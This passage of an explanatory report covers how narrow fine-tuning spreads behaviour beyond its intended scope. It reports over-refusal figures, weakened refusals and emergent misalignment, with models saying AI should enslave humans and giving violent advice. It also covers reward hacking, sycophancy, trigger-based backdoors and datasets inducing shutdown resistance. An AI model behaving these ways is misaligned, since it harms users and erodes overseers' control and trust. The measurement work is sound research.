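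These results weaken the argument of *RL's Razor* that SFT causes forgetting mainly because its training answers come from outside the model. With well-chosen settings, ordinary SFT roughly matched self-distillation on chemistry and tool use, although self-distillation worked over a wider range of learning rates. On the bar exam, however, SFT gained 7.3 points and self-distillation gained 18.5 when Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points on older abilities. Some tasks apparently require larger changes, for which a low learning rate isn't enough.

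InstructReplay's advantage might therefore be smaller against a better-tuned rival. Shi and colleagues trained every full-weight method at a learning rate of 0.00001, twice the rate that proved so damaging in the medical experiment. At a lower rate, plain SFT might have lost much less than 28.1 points, but it might also have learned fewer facts from a single pass. The researchers acknowledge that they did not tune each method separately, so nobody knows how fine-tuning at a low rate without replay would compare. The shop can use both a lower rate and replay, since neither costs much.

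The shop can't find a safe rate by watching the training loss. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, neither the loss nor the size of the weight changes during training clearly distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't. Only testing the old abilities did so reliably. Stopping sooner would not have helped much, because the damage began early.

They did find ways to use fewer tests and training runs. Three tests (MMLU, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. A developer can search for a learning rate by starting with small batches and a rate in the middle of the range. If the older abilities fall by more than two points, the next run uses a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one. In a retrospective test, this search took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings for chemistry and tool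 use, and on the bar exam it came within 2.7 points of the best combined score.

### Averaging weights and training fewer of them

Developers can also undo part of a fine-tune after it has finished. With weight averaging, they take each weight in the old model and the corresponding weight in the new one, and mix them:

$$W_{mix} = (1-a)\,W_{old} + a\,W_{new}$$

Setting a to 0 gives the old model and setting it to 1 gives the new one. With LoRA, this means multiplying the added matrices by a, so the shop can try several values without training again.

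*Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that such a mixture kept general knowledge and could even outperform the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning task. The proposed explanation is that the old model has learned too little about the task, while the fine-tuned model has also learned random quirks of its training set, so a mixture can have a smaller total error than either. The paper proves this for a simplified linear model and supports it with experiments on language models.

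Averaging worked less well in the medical experiment. At the higher learning rate, it raised general ability from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered medical accuracy from 55.8% to 40.1%. Plain SFT at the lower rate scored higher on both measures. Averaging is therefore most useful when the shop already has an over-trained model and doesn't want to repeat the run.

LoRA restrains training from the start. People usually say that it "learns less and forgets less" than full fine-tuning, a phrase from a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, LoRA lost 13.7 points on average on the general tests, about half as much as full SFT. But it gained only 5.1 points on the new facts, a third as much as full SFT, so it lost more for each point it gained.

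The medical results also show LoRA learning very little. With LoRA at the higher learning rate, the two Qwen models kept general scores of 57% and 76%, compared with 33% and 54% with full SFT, but their medical accuracy was only 17% and 24%, compared with 55% and 58%. Gemma, the third model, scored just 12% on general ability with LoRA, which pulls down the average in the table. LoRA might have learned more with better tuning, since Lin, Wang and colleagues report it at the same two learning rates as full fine-tuning, whereas Shi and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for LoRA. An apology needs much less learning than medical arithmetic, so LoRA is a sensible first choice for the shop, as long as the shop runs the same tests afterwards.

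The starting model may matter too. Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. They compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks. They attributed this to long pretraining making the weights more sensitive to later changes. The effect is modest and was found in a small model, and it isn't a reason for the shop to look for a less thoroughly trained one. But when the shop moves to a newer model, fine-tuning settings that used to be safe may no longer be.

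### Refusals after harmless training

Post-training also teaches assistants to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions on making a weapon. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even if all its examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues drew attention to this in their 2024 paper "Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!"

Choudhari and Singh describe the experiment closest to the shop's situation in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned open models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service, then tested them on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. The share of strong refusals fell from an average of 42.6% to single digits. Models trained on messages that still contained personal data did worst, and they also leaked sensitive details, both in harmful answers and in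 reply to unrelated philosophical questions. The shop's complaints contain names, addresses and order numbers, so the shop should replace these with invented ones before training.

Other measurements are less alarming. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained four models with LoRA on harmless tasks and sent them 1,840 unsafe requests. The table shows the percentage of replies that Llama Guard, an automated judge, classed as harmful. Each task's results come from the checkpoint that was most accurate on it.

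| Model | Before | School mathematics | Science with reasoning | Multiple-choice science | True-or-false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

Most of the changes are small, and Qwen 4B usually became safer. The two alarming figures, 48.7% and 35.8%, are probably misleading. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the Qwen models to answer with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked for something dangerous. Llama Guard classed many of these replies as unsafe, although a lone "C" is harmless and shows only that the model had become less capable.

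The result also depended on the test. After training on school mathematics, Llama 8B became safer on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests. A separate judge that checked for refusals generally classified more responses as compliant than Llama Guard classified as harmful, because a model can answer a dangerous question without giving dangerous help. This may explain part of the difference from the results of Choudhari and Singh, who measured refusals, though training on real support messages may also do more damage than training on exam questions.

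Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally declined during the first two epochs and then recovered with further training, for reasons they could not establish. A team that stops after two epochs to avoid over-fitting could therefore stop before safety recovers, so it should test every checkpoint it is considering.

Some methods are meant to protect refusals directly. SafeLoRA compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions in which that training moved them. When a LoRA update departs too far from those directions, SafeLoRA replaces the update with its projection onto them. For Llama 8B trained on school mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA version reduced harmful replies from 6.9% to 3.2% and accuracy from 68.5% to 67.8%. The safest version cut harmful replies to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. For Qwen 8B trained on science questions,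 SafeLoRA reduced both accuracy and safety.

Replay might work here too if the saved answers included the old model's refusals, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. Whatever method the shop uses, it should send the same few hundred unsafe requests to the old and new assistants. Someone should then read every pair of replies where the judge's verdict changed, starting with the very short ones.

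## Detecting a learned pattern outside its intended scope

The shop has to count apologies in the assistant's replies to messages that don't call for one, because none of these tests measures whether the assistant now apologises where it shouldn't.

### Four groups of prompts

The shop first writes down the scope, for example that the assistant should apologise when a customer writes about a parcel that is past its promised date. Staff can then collect four groups of test prompts.

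The in-scope group contains new complaints about late parcels. The similar group contains messages that resemble these complaints but need an ordinary answer, such as "Where is my order?" on the morning the parcel is due, or "Your courier was late last month. Will he be on time today?" The unrelated group contains questions about opening hours, refunds and sofa fabrics. For the last group, staff resend the in-scope complaints under the system prompt the shop uses to sort its incoming mail. The model should then reply only with the name of a department, so an apology would be wrong.

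Narrowness is the in-scope rate minus the mean of the off-scope rates:

$$N = r_{in} - \frac{r_{similar} + r_{unrelated} + r_{other\ prompt}}{3}$$

The table gives invented results for the old model and two checkpoints, as the percentage of replies that apologise for a delay.

| Prompts | Old model | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 3 | 98 | 91 |
| Similar | 2 | 46 | 9 |
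| Unrelated | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| In-scope complaints, mail-sorting prompt | 0 | 21 | 2 |
| Mean off-scope rate | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| Narrowness | 2 | 74 | 87 |

A shop that tested only late-parcel complaints would choose checkpoint A. But suppose customers send 1,000 messages a day, of which 50 are about late parcels, 150 are similar and 800 are unrelated. Checkpoint A would produce 49 wanted apologies and 109 unwanted ones, while checkpoint B would produce about 46 wanted and 22 unwanted.

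The shop should always look at the separate rates as well. Narrowness is zero both for a model that apologises to everybody and for one that never apologises. A narrowness of 60 could mean 60% in scope and 0% elsewhere, or 98% in scope and 38% elsewhere. The mean can also hide one bad group, as it partly does for checkpoint A.

Small test sets miss rare mistakes. If 100 unrelated messages produce no apologies, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. It needs 300 messages without an apology to lower that limit to 1%, which would still allow up to eight misplaced apologies a day.

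Some traits are hardly narrow. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that showed a bad trait in one field of advice, then counted how often the trait appeared in that field and in others. Sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) trained on legal advice appeared about as often in other fields as in law, so its narrowness was close to zero. Unsafe advice spread less completely. The team also counted incoherent replies separately and discarded any result in which they made up a quarter or more of replies. The shop should do the same, since a model that answers questions about sofa fabrics incoherently will rarely apologise for a delay in those answers and could seem narrow.

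### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of over-application in a commercial product is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this began with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

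Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. This option added system prompt instructions to act as an enthusiastic mentor and use playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By these figures, mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. The other third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality.

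The creature words came from a reinforcement learning reward for answers that suited the Nerdy personality. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without creature words, the ones with them tended to score higher on this reward in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as creature mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same relative proportion without it.

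The shop should also compare each off-scope rate with the old model's rate on the same prompts, because narrowness alone would not reveal such a rise. Suppose the share of replies with a goblin goes from 2% to 6% under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.03% to 0.09% under other prompts. Goblins become three times as common everywhere, yet narrowness improves from about 2 percentage points to about 6.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which RL made the words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers went into the SFT data, and training on them made the words even more common.

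OpenAI did not measure the effect of SFT separately. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 learning the habit from the SFT data, but the reward may also have contributed, because OpenAI had started training the model before it found the cause.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent, to suppress mentions of goblins.

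Users and employees noticed the goblins before any test detected them. The four groups only help to count a pattern that somebody has already thought of. To look for others, the shop can compare the old and new models' replies to unrelated messages and sort the words by how much their frequency rose, as it did with the training answers. It should also compare reply lengths, since the shortened answers described earlier were another pattern that spread beyond its intended scope.

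### Refusing harmless requests

Refusals can spread in the same way, from dangerous requests to harmless ones that look similar. Researchers call this over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

In 2023, Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, an early test for this with 250 handwritten safe prompts. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), they identified "lexical overfitting" as a primary cause, in which models react to alarming words regardless of what the request means. Also in 2023, "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs", by Bianchi and colleagues, connected the problem to SFT. A few hundred safety examples in the fine-tuning data made a LLaMA model much safer, but too many made it refuse safe prompts that superficially resembled unsafe ones.

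XSTest has since become too easy for commercial models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six of these models in August 2026, once each. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both classified it as one. The table shows refusals as a percentage of prompts. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests, and the other three tests contain requests that their makers consider harmless. The last column applies the definition of narrowness, with StrongREJECT as the in-scope group and the other three tests as off-scope groups.

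| Model | StrongREJECT | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 73.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1 | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4 | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 87.4 |

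Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 have almost the same narrowness but behave quite differently. Haiku 4.5 refuses nearly all the harmful requests, but also at least a third of the harmless ones in the two harder tests. Opus 5 refuses fewer of both.

The table counts only the model's own refusals. Anthropic also runs a separate classifier that can block a request before or during the model's answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, it blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. If blocked requests count as refusals, Opus 5 rejects 97.1% of the StrongREJECT prompts and its narrowness rises to 79.1. More fine-tuning would not unblock these prompts, so a developer has to find out which part of the system is rejecting requests before trying to fix it.

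Counting stock phrases gives the wrong rates. Across all the prompts, a search for typical refusal openings gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens as if refusing and then answers. For Opus 5, the search gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The shop would also get a wrong rate if it counted every "Sorry", because "Sorry, we don't deliver to Norway" is not the apology it trained the model to give. Staff or a judge model should read the replies and decide which ones contain that apology.

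Rates from different papers may not be comparable, even when the tests have the same name. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 of the XSTest prompts and 962 from OR-Bench, and counts indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Jordan's figures also don't isolate the effect of SFT, because commercial models go through several kinds of training.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

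A narrow fine-tune can also change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to its training examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each training answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no comment pointing out the flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks.

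The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers contained claims that AI should enslave humans, and others contained violent advice for users who had asked for ordinary help. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

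Three sets of control models show that fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause this.

- Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not show the same misbehaviour elsewhere.

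By contrast, the models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. A shop that tested its new assistant only by checking whether it refused unsafe requests could therefore miss this kind of change.

Subtracting the rate on the eight questions from the in-scope rate gives a narrowness of about 60 points. This figure makes the model look safer than it is, since even a small rate of such answers would be unacceptable. But the researchers selected the eight questions, so the 20% rate on them is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

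Training on subjects other than code can also cause the effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) trained GPT-4o to give wrong answers about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model first suggested robbing a bank. Training on wrong answers in any one of many fields had this kind of effect, while training on correct answers did not. RL that rewarded wrong answers also produced it.

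Fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't make every model more misaligned. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code fine-tuning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Finding no misalignment in one model after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that its successor will show none.

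Counting replies can also miss a change while it is small. Betley and colleagues therefore gave a Qwen model the beginning of an answer that could continue with either a harmful or a harmless word, and recorded the probability of the harmful one. After about 40 training steps, this probability kept rising in models trained on insecure code, but levelled off or fell in models trained on secure code.

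With an open-weight model, the shop can directly measure the probability that a reply to an unrelated message opens with "Sorry". If fine-tuning has raised that probability from 0.01% to 0.5%, a sample of 100 replies would more likely than not contain none that open that way.

### The same question in another setting

The fourth group of prompts matters because a model can give good answers in one setting and bad ones in another. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code models to put their answers in a Python template, all of the models gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had shown no misalignment on the ordinary questions.

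They saw the same effect with number sequences. They had GPT-4o continue sequences under a system prompt that told it to be evil, then fine-tuned a model on the results without that prompt. The model gave misaligned answers most often when the test questions had the same layout as the training examples.

Even the speaker labels in the chat template can greatly change how often a model gives misaligned answers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues trained base models on insecure code. 58.2% of answers were misaligned when the template labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", compared with 5.6% when it labelled them "User_1" and "User_2". For models trained on secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%.

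Attempts to confine a behaviour to one system prompt can fail too. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested models trained to give risky advice under system prompts that contained an invented marker word. The misbehaviour also appeared under prompts without the marker. Prompts that negated the original instruction, or replaced the marker with English synonyms, often triggered it as well, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Before the risky-advice training, the four prompts used in one comparison had all produced the same rate of misbehaviour, at most 2%, so their wording alone did not cause it.

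Models can also refuse more often in a new setting. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* reports that invoking legal authority made them more likely to refuse, though one might expect the opposite.

The shop should therefore test the model under every system prompt it uses and under a few variations that share words or layout with the training prompts. It can't test every variation. Betley and colleagues also made models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it.

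### Old bird names

The examples so far contain a wrong answer or an odd word that an attentive reader might spot. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described a stranger effect they called weird generalization. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) recounts that they fine-tuned models on outdated names for birds, and the models began to act as if they were in the nineteenth century in ways unrelated to birds. A test for this fine-tune would need questions from the unrelated group, such as "What year is it?"

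*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a commercial model. A dataset meant to teach business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 was found after release to have made the model more dishonest.

To find more cases, Ye and colleagues used software to search for datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways a reader wouldn't expect. They tested each dataset, typically about 150 examples, by fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on it. The search produced 6,575 datasets across eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm.

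The researchers then showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers, who predicted the side effect correctly in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A leading language model got 86% on the same datasets. Since the software had searched for surprising cases, these figures don't measure how common side effects are in ordinary training data. But they show that reading the examples can't replace testing the trained model, and that it is worth asking a strong model for its predictions before choosing the test questions.

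Ye and colleagues counted a side effect as real only if the new model's rate was above the 95% confidence interval for the old model's rate and at least three replies showed the behaviour. The shop can use part of this rule to avoid mistaking one odd reply for a side effect.

### Traces inside the model

All these tests require someone to choose the questions. With access to the weights, a developer can also look for changes in the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as they process a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave the same 10,000 pieces of random web text to models before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the old activations in the middle layer from the new ones and averaged the result:

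$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h^{new}_{i,j} - h^{old}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here h is the activation vector for text i at position j, and n is the number of texts. If fine-tuning had affected only its own subject, we would expect this average to contain little about that subject, because the texts are unrelated to it.

A method called Patchscope turned the average difference into a ranked list of words. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the kind of training. Adding a scaled copy of the difference to the activations while the fine-tuned model was writing made its text resemble the training data.

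One of their models, from the subliminal learning experiments, had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Its top words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee.

In a test of how useful this is, GPT-5 tried to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had been trained to do. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

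Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of over-fitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they took the direction of the average difference between the two models' activations and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along it with the original model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tried. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in two of them, so the trace had been making those models worse at predicting such text. In the third, a Gemma model, it rose slightly, about as much as when they replaced activations along unrelated directions.

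Mixing other data into the training set weakens the trace. The researchers added web text to 40,000 training examples that taught false facts. One piece of web text for every ten examples was enough to reduce the trace substantially. With equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. In a Llama model, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the trace to its normal level, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training, which already covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

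The shop could use this method on an open-weight model to see whether words about late parcels turn up when the model processes text about gardening. A strong trace would be a reason to write more test questions, but it wouldn't measure how often the assistant apologises to the wrong customers. A weak trace doesn't rule out other problems, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. If the shop mixes ordinary replies into its training set and the trace disappears, the shop still has to run the four groups of prompts again.

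## Why learned patterns spread, and what predicts how far

The shop can use the four groups of prompts to measure how far a pattern has spread, but only after it has trained a model. If it could predict the spread, it would know which settings to try and which prompts to worry about. Several research groups have proposed explanations, and the basic one can be illustrated with a model that has only two weights.

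### Spread in a model with two weights

This model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results, so its output for weights (w₁, w₂) and input (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose a developer wants the output at (1, 0) to rise by 1. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of the training input, adding (1, 0) to them in total. The output at (0.6, 0.8) also rises, by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The output at (0, 1) stays the same.

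The input (1, 0) can stand for a complaint about a late parcel, (0.6, 0.8) for "Where is my order?" and (0, 1) for a question about sofa fabrics. The developer never asked for the output at (0.6, 0.8) to change, but it did because it depends partly on the weight that training changed.

Adding (1, −0.75) to the weights would also raise the output at (1, 0) by 1, and it would leave the output at (0.6, 0.8) unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But this change to the weights is larger, with length 1.25 instead of 1, and it lowers the output at (0, 1) by 0.75. Gradient descent reaches this solution only if the training set also includes (0.6, 0.8) with its old output as a contrast example.

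For small changes in its weights, a language model behaves almost like a linear model. The gradient of its output with respect to the weights takes the place of the input. Training on one prompt therefore changes the output for another to the extent that their gradients point the same way.

### A lower bound on the spread

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues formalize this as a theorem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. The fine-tuning tangent space, T, is the set of all weighted sums of the gradients of the model's outputs on the fine-tuning examples, taken at the starting weights. It contains the directions in which training first moves the weights.

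Let J_x be the matrix of gradients for a prompt x, and average over the prompts whose answers should stay the same:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_x\left[J_x^\top J_x\right]$$

If the weights move by a small step v, then vᵀKv is approximately the mean squared change in the outputs for those prompts. The tangent-space overlap, γ, comes from the step of length 1 within T that changes them least:

$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v \in T,\ \|v\|=1} v^\top K v$$

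In the two-weight model, T is the line through (1, 0). If half the off-scope prompts are (0.6, 0.8) and half are (0, 1), a step of length 1 along that line causes a mean squared change of (0.36 + 0)/2 = 0.18, so γ is √0.18, or about 0.42.

Awasthi and colleagues define spillover as half the mean squared change in the off-scope outputs. They prove that

$$\text{spillover} \geq c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{max}}\right)^2$$

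Here ‖r₀‖ is the total distance the outputs on the fine-tuning examples have to move, σ_max is the most a step of length 1 can move them, and c is a constant. (This leaves out a scaling factor that can be set to 1.) In the example, ‖r₀‖ and σ_max are both 1 and the spillover is 0.09.

The proof shows why keeping the new weights close to the old ones does not prevent spillover. To fit the examples, the weights must move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ_max. If they move only a little, they stay almost entirely within the tangent space, where the overlap guarantees an effect on other prompts. If a developer stops halfway, at (0.5, 0), the output at (0.6, 0.8) rises by only 0.3, but the repair also shrinks, because the output at (1, 0) rises by only 0.5.

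To test the theory, the researchers pretrained small models on two groups of inputs, then fine-tuned them on 32 relabelled examples from one group and measured the change on the other. Each group lay near a six-dimensional subspace. As the groups went from sharing none of their six directions to all six, the mean squared change rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in a model with one attention layer. Penalizing weight changes made the weights move less, but the change on the other group remained large wherever the overlap was large.

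In another experiment, spillover grew as the second group of inputs moved further from the training examples. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that distance between inputs can't explain spillover. However, they increased the distance by making the inputs larger, and a linear model's output changes more for larger inputs anyway. The experiment shows that distance doesn't always protect against spillover, but it is weak evidence about two prompts of similar size.

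The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, whereas SFT uses the log loss described earlier. It also becomes less useful as the number of examples grows, because γ depends only on the one direction that affects off-scope outputs least. Suppose the developer trains on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the only off-scope input is (0.6, 0.8). A step along (0.8, −0.6) doesn't change the off-scope output, so γ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet raising both training outputs by 1 would raise the off-scope output by 1.4. The shop's 300 answers contain thousands of tokens, so its overlap could easily be close to zero even while the apologies spread everywhere. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs a detailed test on real language models.

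### Distance from the default persona

The shop also worries that behaviour will spread between system prompts, so that the assistant apologises, for example, when it should be sorting mail. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that this depends on which character the training prompt brings out. They hypothesise that a model's default persona also influences its behaviour when a prompt asks for a different character. If the training prompt brings out a character close to the default persona, fine-tuning changes what the characters share, and the new behaviour appears under other prompts too. The behaviour tends to stay with the trained character if that character is very different from the default.

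In a small experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, with no system prompt, raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt that told the fine-tuned model to refuse such requests lowered the rate only to 26.2%. When a prompt told the original model to accept everything, it accepted only 76.1% of the harmful requests.

For the main test, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising users for their answers to sums, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The last is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how the work is graded. The users' answers were all correct in training, and the researchers measured sycophancy by how often the fine-tuned models approved wrong answers. They used 15 system prompts for each behaviour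 and fine-tuned each model separately with each prompt, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant" and instructions to act as a merchant, an angel or an amnesiac.

Before training, they ran each model on 10,000 pieces of web text under each prompt s and averaged its activations at the last input token, giving a vector μ_ℓ(s) for each layer ℓ. The distance from the default prompt s₀, which adds no system message, is

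$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[1 - \cos\big(\mu_\ell(s), \mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\right]$$

where L is a band of middle layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a prompt that hardly changes the model's state has a distance near zero.

The further a training prompt was from the default, the less often the learned behaviour tended to appear under other system prompts. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. In a straight-line fit, distance would account for roughly half of the variation for Qwen and a third for Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore present distance as a way to rank prompts, and warn that it doesn't estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

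To compare trigger phrases, the researchers in the same paper trained Llama to give risky financial advice under four system messages, then asked it general questions under those messages and others. When the message gave an arbitrary session number, 57.1% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 48.8% under other prompts, a difference of only 8 points. The difference was 11 points for a random code, 21 for a date, and 39 for an instruction to be a homunculus, an artificial being from alchemy. An unusual character confined the behaviour better than an unusual string, but still not very well.

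Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to find out where the models stored the new behaviour. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. If the behaviour becomes less common after this replacement, the replaced activations contribute to it. They patched the activations either at the system prompt and the opening of the user's turn, or at the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn.

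Patching the system prompt had the larger effect in models whose behaviour had stayed narrow, while patching the assistant markers tended to matter more in models whose behaviour had spread. For the reward-hacking model trained as "a helpful assistant", patching those markers at layer 16 lowered the hacking rate from 72% to 46%. This makes sense because the markers are the same in every conversation, so anything the model associates with them can appear in any conversation.

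This is only a correlation, and the prompts differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. Before teaching the model a behaviour, they trained it to answer web text under one prompt as it would have answered under another. Some of their results appear below, with narrowness in percentage points. The "Playful" prompt asks for a nerdy, playful mentor, and the model learned each behaviour under that prompt after this training.

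| First training stage | Distance of "Playful" from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful made like default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful made like a competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Playful made like an amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| An echo made like an amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

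Bringing the playful prompt close to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, which is good evidence that the relationship is causal. In the control (bottom row), the distance barely changed, but sycophancy still became 9 points less narrow. Some of the fall from 26.0 to 5.6 may therefore be an effect that any extra round of training would have.

Earlier fine-tuning on an unrelated task can have a similar effect. Training on goblins under the default prompt reduced the narrowness of sycophancy later learned under other prompts, from 20.7 to 7.4. If a shop patches its assistant repeatedly, each repair might therefore spread further than the last, even if the shop prepares them all with the same care.

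### A line from one field of advice to another

Zhao and colleagues changed the system prompt. Mukherjee and colleagues, who studied sycophancy and unsafe advice, instead changed the subject of the questions. They found that the rate of a bad trait in the field where a model learned it predicts its rate in another field.

The relationship is a straight line after a probit transform. The probit of a rate p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. The transform stretches out the ends of the scale, where a change from 98% to 99% halves the number of exceptions. The line is

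$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in})$$

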